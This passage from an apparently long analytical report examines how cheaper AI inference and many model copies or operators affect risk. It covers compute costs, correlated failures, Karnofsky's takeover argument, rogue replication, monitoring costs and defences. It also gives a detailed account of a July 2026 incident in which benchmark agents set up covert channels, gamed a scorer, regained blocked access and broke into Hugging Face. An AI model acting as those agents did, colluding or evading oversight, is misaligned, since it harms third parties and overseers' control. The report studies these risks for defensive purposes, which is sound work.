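If prices fall 13-fold a year, a buyer who can spend a tenth as much as the first users would wait about 11 months for the same capability. If they fall 5.3-fold a year, the wait would be about 17 months. It can be much shorter if the developer sells a cheaper version itself. GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at 22% of the cost per task. At these rates, a price drop of that size would take 7 to 11 months, but the actual wait was less than a month.

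The evidence for a widening gap is more mixed. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of record performance rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A buyer with a fixed budget still kept up fairly well on two of the three benchmarks, but not on the third, GPQA Diamond.

The rising cost of record-setting results also excludes fewer people than its growth rate suggests. o3's ARC-AGI run in December 2024 cost about $3,000 per task, too much for most individuals to try even one. Astra cost $3.26 per task on the Intelligence Index, so an individual can afford one task but not 10,000 a day. At current prices, the cost of the best models mostly limits how many copies a small operator can run.

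These price series show that more people could afford a given capability, but not how many of them started using it.

### The cost of running Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral offered a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own service on October 6, 2026, and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. It released them on October 29, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

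The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 52 billion per token. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 525 GB. Several sets of Nvidia chips can hold them:

| Hardware | Total memory | Left over for conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | 115 GB |
| 4 H200s | 564 GB | 39 GB |
| 2 B300s | 576 GB | 51 GB |

All the examples in Mistral's documentation use eight GPUs. Mistral also offers a compressed version of the model for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B300, so an operator with H100s may need a 4-bit version in another format.

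At the 2025 price of about $26,000 per chip, eight H100s cost about $208,000, not including the rest of the server, networking or space to house it. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour costs $16 an hour, $384 a day or about $140,000 a year. Buying becomes cheaper than renting after about 19 months of continuous use, if the buyer's only cost besides the chips is electricity at 80 cents an hour.

Training a model like this requires far more money than running it. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, while running the finished model for a weekend costs less than $800.

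Whether the server is cheaper than a hosted model depends on how busy it is. One agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $89 per million. Now suppose the server handles 100 conversations at once, each with a cache of 1 GB. By the memory-bandwidth formula for batching, it could then produce up to 3,840 tokens a second, at a cost of $1.16 per million. The break-even volume is:

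**break-even tokens per hour = hourly cost of server / hosted price per token**

If a hosting company charged $5 per million output tokens and nothing for input, the server would cost the same as the hosted service at 3.2 million output tokens an hour, or about 18 agents writing continuously. If the company charged less than $1.16 per million, the server would cost more even at full capacity.

The answer depends heavily on which other model the server is compared with. AISI calculated what a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens would cost at each developer's advertised prices. The next table shows how many of these runs a buyer could get for $384, the server's daily cost.

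| Hosted model | Cost per run | Runs for $384 | Tokens for $384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | 4.5 | 450 million |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 8.3 | 830 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 323 | 32 billion |

The full server could handle at most about 8.6 billion tokens a day at 25 input tokens per output token, and fewer with long contexts. For an operator with enough work, it could therefore be cheaper than hosted Opus or GLM-5.2, but not DeepSeek's model. The table compares equal numbers of tokens, which don't necessarily produce equal results. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far in the simulated attack as Opus or GLM-5.2, and Mistral Large 4 might also do better or worse.

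Companies need a separate commercial licence to offer Mistral Large 4 as a service, according to news.at, so competition may lower its hosted price less than it lowers those of other open-weight models. A high hosted price would make running the model privately more attractive.

Most small operators will still find it cheaper to rent a model from a provider, which can keep its servers busy with requests from many customers. Those who run a model themselves probably include an unusually large share of people who care about privacy, independence or avoiding refusals. Mistral reports that its model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but this offers little protection against an operator willing to retrain it.

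### How far cheaper and open models lag

Operators who run a model on their own hardware instead of using a provider have to settle for older capabilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, close to the 52 that OpenAI's o1 scored in December 2024.

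The card cost less than $2,500, or about 10 cents an hour if it runs continuously for three years, not counting electricity and the rest of the computer. Most of the world's people can't spend $2,500 on a card. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes models able to run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people, which is too optimistic for models that need this card. Memory prices have also surged since then, which may have made such cards more expensive.

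Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the delay on real work may be somewhat longer. The estimate is also old, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work on the subject up to November 2026, includes no later estimate for consumer hardware.

More recent estimates cover open-weight models of any size, most of which need a server. Epoch AI compares them on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The other estimates in the table are for single fields:

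| Comparison | Date of estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One consumer card, four general measures (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Open weights, Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open weights, Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open weights, cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open weights, furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
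| Open weights, cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure is an average since January 2026. It corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Comparisons between individual models are imprecise. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, but their uncertainty ranges overlap enough that either model could be better.

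The increase from three months to four is small enough to be noise. If a buyer on a fixed budget advances two thirds as fast as the record, that buyer falls another four months behind every year. The open-weight models fell behind more slowly than that, perhaps because their developers also increased their spending or trained on the outputs of closed models.

AISI used two kinds of test. In one, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. The other was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected company.

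AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap in cyber capabilities had narrowed. In October, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap grew again.

A delay measured this way covers only capabilities that open models have already matched. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI says it can't predict from its result whether open models will match them. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

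A model that trails the frontier can still do serious work cheaply. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

### Who owns the computing power

The number of operators can grow by thousands without changing where most copies run. If 10,000 new operators each ran Mistral Large 4 on eight H100s of their own, they would together have 80,000 H100s, or about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power in January 2026.

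A few large companies are adding capacity on a far larger scale. Epoch AI projects that the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, will spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. They spent $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $141 billion in the quarter before. Some of this money pays for things other than AI, and the total doesn't show each company's share of the world's chips. But spending on this scale makes it very unlikely that small operators are catching up in capacity.

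Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use, because cloud companies rent their chips to others. The leading AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Du's estimates suggest that the market for model access has also become less concentrated.

Chip owners still have some power over operators who rent from them. A cloud company can end a contract even if it never sees the output of the customer's model. It has no such power over someone with a gaming card at home, but that person can run only a small model and relatively few copies of it.

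A shortage of computing power would strengthen the large companies' position, because customers with large contracts would probably get capacity first. The number of operators could then keep growing while most copies of the best models ran for a few customers.

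## Risks from many copies of one model

Running more copies of a model repeats its flaws as well as its abilities, because they all have the same weights.

### Rare failures in a large population

As an illustration, suppose 7 million copies of a model each do 20 tasks a day, and each task has a one-in-a-million chance of serious misconduct, such as breaking into another company's system to finish a job. The expected number of cases is:

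**7,000,000 × 20 × 1/1,000,000 = 140 a day**

The 7 million figure is Epoch AI's median estimate of how many human-equivalent workers OpenAI could run in autumn 2025, used here as the number of copies. The other two numbers are invented.

The developer would probably not find this flaw by testing ordinary tasks before release. With 10,000 tests, it would have a 1% chance of seeing even one case. It would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance, and the 7 million copies would do that many tasks in half an hour. Tests designed to provoke misconduct can find the flaw much sooner, but only if their designers guess roughly what triggers it.

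A monitor that catches 99% of cases would still miss about 500 a year. If it also wrongly flagged one harmless task in 1,000, it would produce 140,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

If the population grew 8.3-fold in a year, as in the earlier estimate for workers at a fixed capability, there would be about 1,160 cases of misconduct a day. To keep the number at 140, the developer would have to cut the rate of misconduct by a factor of 8.3.

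If people doing the same work committed serious misconduct once in 100,000 tasks, there would be 1,400 cases a day, so these totals don't show that AI is more dangerous than the people it replaces. The total matters most if a single case can do irreparable harm or if many cases happen at once.

### When copies fail together

Suppose *N* copies each have a probability *p* of failing on a given day, and *r* is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. If *r* is 0, the copies fail independently. If *r* is 1, either all of them fail or none do. Then:

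**average number of failures = Np**

**variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]**

Each copy contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and its correlation with each of the other *N* − 1 copies adds *rp*(1 − *p*). The average doesn't depend on *r*.

The table shows the results for 10,000 copies that each fail on 1% of days. The variance alone doesn't determine the chance of a mass failure, so the middle row assumes that on one day in 1,000, some input reaches every copy and makes them all fail. On other days, each copy fails independently with a probability of about 0.9%.

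| Correlation | Average failures per day | Standard deviation | Chance that all 10,000 fail on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | Practically zero |
| About 0.1 | 100 | 313 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 995 | 1% |

A response team that can handle 500 failures a day would cope easily if the copies were independent. In the middle row, it would also cope on 999 days out of 1,000, but would leave 9,500 failures unattended on the other day. A developer that looked only at the average, or at a few quiet months, could not tell the two cases apart.

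If one copy checks another and each has a 1% chance of failing, both fail in 1 in 10,000 cases when their failures are independent. A correlation of 0.1 between their failures makes this about 11 times as likely.

The correlation between copies' failures probably varies by type of failure. Copies have different instructions and tasks, and their output is partly random, so occasional arithmetic errors may be almost independent across copies, unlike responses to a misleading input.

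Copies may also share values. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, imagines in an interview with Rodriguez that up to five companies each run a million copies of one to three models. He counts this as about ten minds making almost every decision, because a million copies add no new values.

Shared weights also make flaws easier to fix. Once a developer can reproduce a failure in one copy, the developer can study the cause there and update all the copies it runs. A company whose million employees shared a bad habit would have to retrain each of them. But the developer has to notice the flaw first, and an update that introduces a new flaw also reaches every copy.

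### Karnofsky's argument from numbers to power

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky considers what would happen if the copies worked together against people. He argues that they could win even if none of them were smarter than a skilled human. His argument has four premises:

1. Each copy can do any intellectual work that a person can do remotely from a computer.
2. The developer can run several hundred million copies on the chips that trained the model. The copies can then earn money to rent more chips and find ways to use them more efficiently.
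3. The copies aim to disempower humanity and coordinate with each other to do it, along with the AI systems that people would turn to for help.
4. The copies can get enough physical resources to protect themselves from shutdown and later overpower human armies.

Karnofsky assumes the third premise for the sake of argument and leaves motive to other essays. His conclusion therefore covers what such a population could do but not how likely it is to try.

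He defends the fourth premise in more detail. He expects people to give AI systems control of many vehicles, robots and weapons because it is profitable. The systems would mostly behave well in the meantime, much as rebels avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. They would also need a base that people could not easily shut down. To get one, they might pay, deceive or threaten people to rent servers and property for them, or falsify a company's records so that its servers seemed to be doing ordinary work.

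Karnofsky agrees that people could make a takeover harder by switching off the servers, but thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way around this. He gives examples of how they might, but doesn't show that these methods would work against people trying to prevent them.

Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that they won't if the systems have more in common with each other than with the people they work for. That reply depends entirely on the third premise. If different AI systems have conflicting aims, their total number is a poor measure of the danger.

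*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response by a self-described non-specialist, expresses doubt that people could manage so many workers, although more capable AI systems might manage them instead. Turning research into products would also require factories, trials and regulatory approval, which extra copies can speed up only partly.

According to the response, a takeover is still plausible, but the argument probably doesn't depend on hundreds of millions of copies, and military competition is likely to matter more. Rival governments might build AI research sites with their own power supplies and protection against missiles, which would give a hostile AI a ready-made base.

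Karnofsky thinks a world with few AI systems could in many ways be more dangerous, because a single system could copy itself with little competition for server space. If he is right, the number of copies people pay for is a poor measure of this risk. The number a given set of chips can run matters more, because it limits how far a system could multiply on hardware it had seized.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work show that the first premise doesn't hold yet. The third premise is the hardest to assess, and it is where having many copies of the same model instead of many different systems could matter most.

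### Would copies cooperate?

*Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI* suggests that copies could cooperate without communicating. Each copy knows that the others reason the same way, so it can predict what they will do and has more reason to trust them.

Copies of a model can have different aims even though their weights are identical. If two copies each try to win the same contract for different clients, they reason the same way but have opposing interests. Copies would share an aim if training gave them a goal for the world as a whole, but not if it taught each one to succeed at its own task.

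Experiments suggest that models treat copies of themselves differently from other AIs. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play a game in which each player decides how much to put into a shared pool that benefits everyone. They told each model that it was playing against either another AI agent or itself. Models that were told they were playing against themselves cooperated more in some settings and less in others.

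*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own. Copies of the same model have the most similar mistakes, which is another reason not to rely on one copy to check another.

These are small, artificial tests. Much stronger evidence of cooperation came from an accident in July 2026.

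### The attack on Hugging Face

From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit a specific weakness in a piece of software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability.

Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

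*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered a way to leave messages for each other in a shared internal system. On the evening of July 8, one agent used it to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI gave Wijk and Cotra, who work for METR, and Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, access to the agents' messages and written reasoning.

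By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents developed a rough organisation. One of them sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of their work on to others. The agents agreed on ways to claim a job, ask others to wait and veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

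On July 10, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them with the group. The agents broke into its systems the next day, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in. The attackers gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons the investigators don't know, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

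### What the agents were trying to do

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. They used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

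OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. The accounts differ in degree, since many agents had both motives and the investigators often found them hard to separate. In both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to try to pass a test.

The attack was also unnecessary, because the agents could have submitted the correct answers they had worked out within hours. They expected the scorer to read their records and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, but OpenAI had not included such a check.

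Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One justified continuing by saying "task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back on ethical grounds, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

### Why they helped each other

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not see what happened next. Several agents therefore left behind programs that would report on the scorer to the agents still running, even though they could have lost their own scores if the programs malfunctioned. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone.

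Many of the agents that volunteered to end their runs early gave up little, because they had little time left or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. Other agents also pressed them to go ahead. But at least one volunteer still had a very large budget.

This cooperation may be due more to training than to shared weights. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes they generalised this habit to unofficial channels. It also found that serious unauthorised communication became much more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the agents didn't need to be copies of the same model to cooperate.

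A habit learned in training is present in every copy. The high rate of participation would be expected if failures are strongly correlated, but it doesn't give a value for *r* because the agents were also persuading each other.

The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the events under investigation, to analyse most of them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they could not rule that out.

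### What the attack shows about larger populations

The attack shows that hundreds of AI agents can organise themselves without anyone telling them to, and that a group can attempt things a single agent can't. This makes the coordination half of Karnofsky's third premise more believable. It supports the other half much less, since the agents showed no sign of wanting power over people and rarely tried to hide from them.

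It's also unclear how well this kind of cooperation would scale. The agents duplicated work, ignored requests to wait and sometimes overwrote each other's files. By July 13, they still had no general way to trick the scorer. A thousand times as many agents might find one quickly, or might mostly disrupt each other's work.

If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them joined the message board. Agents were more likely to join if their task was hard and they were allowed to reason for longer. Cheaper inference could therefore raise this risk even if buyers spend all the savings on longer reasoning and run no extra copies.

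OpenAI calls the attack an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. In a later test, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's public products. Running 100 times as many agents would cancel that reduction if each agent acted independently. If an attack requires several agents to find each other and join in, making each one less likely to join could reduce the risk by much more than 100-fold.

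### Stopping every copy

A provider can stop all the copies it runs, which is a real advantage over having to find and stop thousands of separate attackers. OpenAI did this in July, but not in time to prevent the attack:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 13 | Agents in training start using a shared system as a message board |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to agents misusing the system, but they decide not to stop the test |
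| July 5 | OpenAI takes the system offline after an outage and finds that agents had gained administrator access |
| July 7 | Testing resumes with a new copy of the system |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI receives another alert, stops the tests and links its agents to the attack |
| July 23 | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work with the research model's family |
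| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed or failed to act on warnings before the attack. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot that may be the last. Karnofsky responded to the objection that people would notice a takeover coming by saying that noticing might not be enough. In this case, staff noticed the message board two weeks before the attack, but the leaders responsible for security did not yet understand its significance.

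The July 5 response also shows the limits of fixing a flaw in every copy at once. OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used, but they still tended to look for such routes and found another within days. Removing that tendency would have meant retraining or withdrawing the model.

Stopping the copies doesn't remove what they leave behind. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI could at least search its own systems for leftover files and shut down every copy of the research model, because it had never released the weights.

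## Risks from many operators running different models

OpenAI could shut down every copy of its research model because it ran them all. Nobody has that power when thousands of operators run different models and each decides how closely to supervise its own. A single careless operator can cause harm, and so can bad interactions between the systems of many careful operators.

### The least careful operator

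Suppose each of *M* operators has a small chance *q* of running a dangerous system unsupervised. If the operators are independent:

**chance of at least one dangerous system = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*M***

The table assumes that *q* is 1 in 10,000. The first two rows use the operator counts from the earlier hypothetical market, before and after households could afford an agent.

| Operators | Expected number of dangerous systems | Chance of at least one |
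|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,101 | 1 | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Practically 100% |

To keep the chance at 1% among a million operators, each of them would have to reduce *q* to about 1 in 100 million.

In practice, many operators use the same models and agent software, so their risks aren't independent. Suppose the 10,101 operators are split evenly among ten programs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unsafe default setting. The chance of at least one dangerous system drops from 64% to 0.1%, but if one program has the unsafe setting, about 1,000 operators will run dangerous systems at the same time.

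New operators may also be less careful than existing ones, especially if they run open-weight models to avoid refusals. If *q* is 1 in 1,000 for the 10,000 new operators, the expected number of dangerous systems rises from 1 to 10.

Competition can make everyone less careful. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that safety checks take time and computing power, which puts careful agents at a disadvantage. If a task costs $1 without monitoring and $1.20 with it, and customers can't tell the difference, most will choose the cheaper agent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful sellers charge more, but acknowledge that a task's risks are often hard to estimate in advance. But a well-publicised accident could make many operators more careful at once.

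The formula gives the probability that at least one system is dangerous, but not how much harm it would do. Someone with one gaming card can do much less damage than a company with a data centre, so a 64% chance of at least one dangerous system could be a minor problem or a very serious one, depending on who runs it.

### Harm that no single system causes

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how people could lose control of society without a sudden takeover. Trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, than for goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap. A police force might improve its figures by suppressing complaints, and a company might raise its profits by manipulating its customers.

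People could correct these problems at first by choosing better measures. As the economy became more complicated, they would need AI to help choose those measures, and that AI would also pursue something easy to measure. Christiano thinks there might never be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people would be getting richer for a while.

In the second part of Christiano's scenario, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They perform well in training and behave well in use because doing so gains them influence. Christiano doesn't know how common such systems would be. If they became common enough, a war or a serious cyberattack could make some automated systems fail, which would disrupt others until people could no longer recover control.

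A large and varied population of AIs gives influence-seeking systems more opportunities, but Christiano thinks the same problems could arise within a single AI lab if progress were fast enough.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) puts more emphasis on competition. In its main story, software that automates management spreads through every industry because companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with each other and eventually need nothing from anyone else. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators find it hard to prove any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water.

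Critch then changes the details of the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones. All the versions end the same way because competitive pressure drives them. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against harming people and reducing the competitive pressure.

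One objection is that a company whose AI systems faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and productive. Such a company would have no obvious reason to destroy drinking water, because its shareholders need it too.

But a company can serve its own shareholders and still help cause a result that all shareholders dislike. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can earn $1 million from an activity that causes $5 million of damage, spread equally across the owners of all the companies. A company that goes ahead gains its owners $995,000, because they bear only $5,000 of the damage it causes. But if all the companies go ahead, each company's owners gain $1 million and lose $5 million. Governments can prevent this by taxing or banning the activity, so Critch's scenario also requires governments to fail to do so.

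Christiano and Critch describe scenarios and present no measurements. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits one part of Christiano's account, because the agents pursued a test score at the expense of what the test was for, but it isn't evidence that people are losing influence over society as a whole.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Experiments on groups of AI systems provide more direct evidence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures in such groups into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

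Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for models without this training. Each set of rules works well on its own, so testing either model alone would not have revealed the problem. Hammond and colleagues expect more capable agents to miscoordinate less because they can communicate better.

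Conflict, in a broad sense, occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome even though another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In a benchmark called GovSim, groups of agents share a resource, such as a lake full of fish, and each decides how much to take. Of the 15 language models tested, the best kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Another experiment tested five language models by having them control eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts in some way, even when peaceful options were available.

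Aligning each agent better with its operator doesn't prevent this type of failure, because operators have conflicting interests. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. The assistant does what its user wants, but if everyone has one, nobody can get a table. Few people would have paid for this when agents were expensive.

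Collusion means that agents cooperate when people want them to compete. Many German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. In places with two competing stations, adopting the algorithms raised margins over the wholesale price by 28%. If the margin had been 10 cents a litre, drivers would have paid about 3 cents more. Across all areas with more than one station, margins rose by 9%.

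Of the three studies, the petrol study is the strongest evidence that such failures happen outside the laboratory, but its algorithms were much simpler than current AI agents. The driving experiment used models that are now old, and newer ones might do better. The petrol results suggest that extra operators can reduce some risks, since prices rose more where only two sellers competed, but with a shared resource such as the lake, more operators would probably make the problem worse.

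### General ability in a group of lesser agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that the first AI with roughly human-level ability across most fields might be a group of agents instead of a single model. They call this "patchwork AGI". For example, one agent could plan a financial report, a second could search for news, a third could extract figures from company filings and a fourth could analyse them. Together they could produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

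Part of the argument for connecting many specialised agents is cost. Suppose a job has 100 steps. A frontier model costs 20 cents per step, while a small model can do 90 of the steps for 1 cent each. Using the frontier model for everything costs $20, but using it only for the ten hard steps brings the total to $2.90. Buyers therefore have a reason to combine specialised agents even if frontier models also get cheaper.

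A group like this could become dangerous without any developer having tested it as a whole. Its abilities might improve gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

Creating such a group takes more than cheap tokens, because companies also have to connect agents to their software and reorganise work around them. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse while this is expensive, but to grow very quickly if common standards make it easy.

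Current groups of agents often fail at ordinary work. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, describes a study that identified 14 ways such groups fail, using 1,600 records from seven systems for running them. He also says experience with coding agents has shown that groups are the wrong tool for focused coding. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face achieved some things together that a single agent probably could not have. Groups can clearly do things their members can't do alone, but there is little evidence yet that they can turn narrow agents into a general one.

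### AI systems without an owner

Some AI systems might eventually run without any human operator. Someone could set one up and abandon it, or a misaligned system could escape from its developer. To keep running without stealing computing power, it would have to pay its own costs:

**income per hour > cost of inference per hour + cost of hardware per hour**

A system that buys tokens from a provider mainly pays for inference, while one that runs its own weights mainly pays for hardware.

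Suppose an agent earns $2 an hour and costs $5 an hour to run, so someone has to cover the other $3. If its cost falls *f*-fold a year and its income falls *h*-fold, it breaks even after:

**years to break even = ln(cost / income) / ln(*f* / *h*)**

If the cost falls 5.3-fold a year, as it did on GPQA Diamond, and the agent's income stays the same, it breaks even in less than seven months. But other copies can do the same work at the same cost, so competition will probably lower its income. If its income falls threefold a year, breaking even takes about 19 months. If its income falls as fast as the cost, the agent never breaks even.

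Competition lowers the profit per copy, but a market may still support more copies as costs fall. If customers spend $10,000 an hour on some type of work and each copy costs $1 an hour to run, that spending can cover at most 10,000 copies. If the cost drops to 10 cents and spending stays the same, the maximum rises to 100,000.

Most of those copies would probably have owners, because an ownerless system has extra costs. It has to avoid detection and can't easily sign a contract or open a bank account. If competition lowers the price of honest work to what it costs an ordinary operator, an ownerless system with 30% higher costs will lose money. It might then depend on fraud or other crimes, which would give people more reason to look for it.

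METR has described a threat model in which AI systems get hold of a model's weights, acquire money and computing power, and make copies of themselves that people struggle to shut down. AISI tests some of the abilities this would require. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 simplified tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining resources than at setting up copies and keeping them running.

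AISI considered these models unlikely to succeed in real conditions and knew of no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously. It also cautioned that a model could pass every test and still be unable to complete the whole process. A system with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would get through all four only 13% of the time. Many systems could make many attempts, although each failure might alert defenders. The results are more than a year old, and models have improved considerably since, especially at hacking.

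*Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative to the AI 2027 scenario, describes ownerless AI systems appearing in mid-2026, after the release of capable open models, and reaching about 100,000 copies by November. Nobody publishes a count of such systems, so the forecast is hard to check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers and at its expense, so they were not ownerless.

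### Paying for detection and defence

Cheap inference also makes AI systems cheaper to monitor. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, recommends automated monitoring that flags unusual behaviour while an agent is working and either stops the agent or alerts a person.

In the previous section's example, 7 million copies did 140 million tasks a day. If a monitor reads 20,000 tokens per task at $1 per million, monitoring costs $2.8 million a day. A tenfold price cut lowers this to $280,000. But people also have to review the tasks it flags, and their time doesn't get cheaper. If the monitor wrongly flags one task in 1,000 and each takes ten minutes to check, the false alarms alone require about 2,900 full-time reviewers. A second AI system could filter out many of them if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the monitor.

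The least careful operators are also the least likely to pay for monitoring, so banks, hosting companies and potential victims need defences that work no matter who runs the attacking system. Hugging Face, for example, locked out the last of OpenAI's agents about a week before OpenAI linked them to the attack.

Attackers benefit from cheap inference too, and some defences can't speed up as much as attacks. A browser developer could easily afford the kind of analysis GLM-5.3 did on Firefox's security fixes, but users would stay exposed until they received the update.

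Tomašev and colleagues propose defences for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. Each agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner and leave a deposit that it could lose for harmful behaviour. Small fees could discourage agents from flooding others with requests. If a request costs a tenth of a cent in tokens, sending a million costs $1,000. A fee of 1 cent per request would raise that to $11,000, but would add only $1 for someone who sends 100 requests.

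Some argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful AI, because regulators can see what agents exchange more easily than what happens inside a model. This is plausible for agents that need access to a regulated market, but an operator who runs an open-weight model privately can stay outside that market.

### Older models beside a stronger frontier

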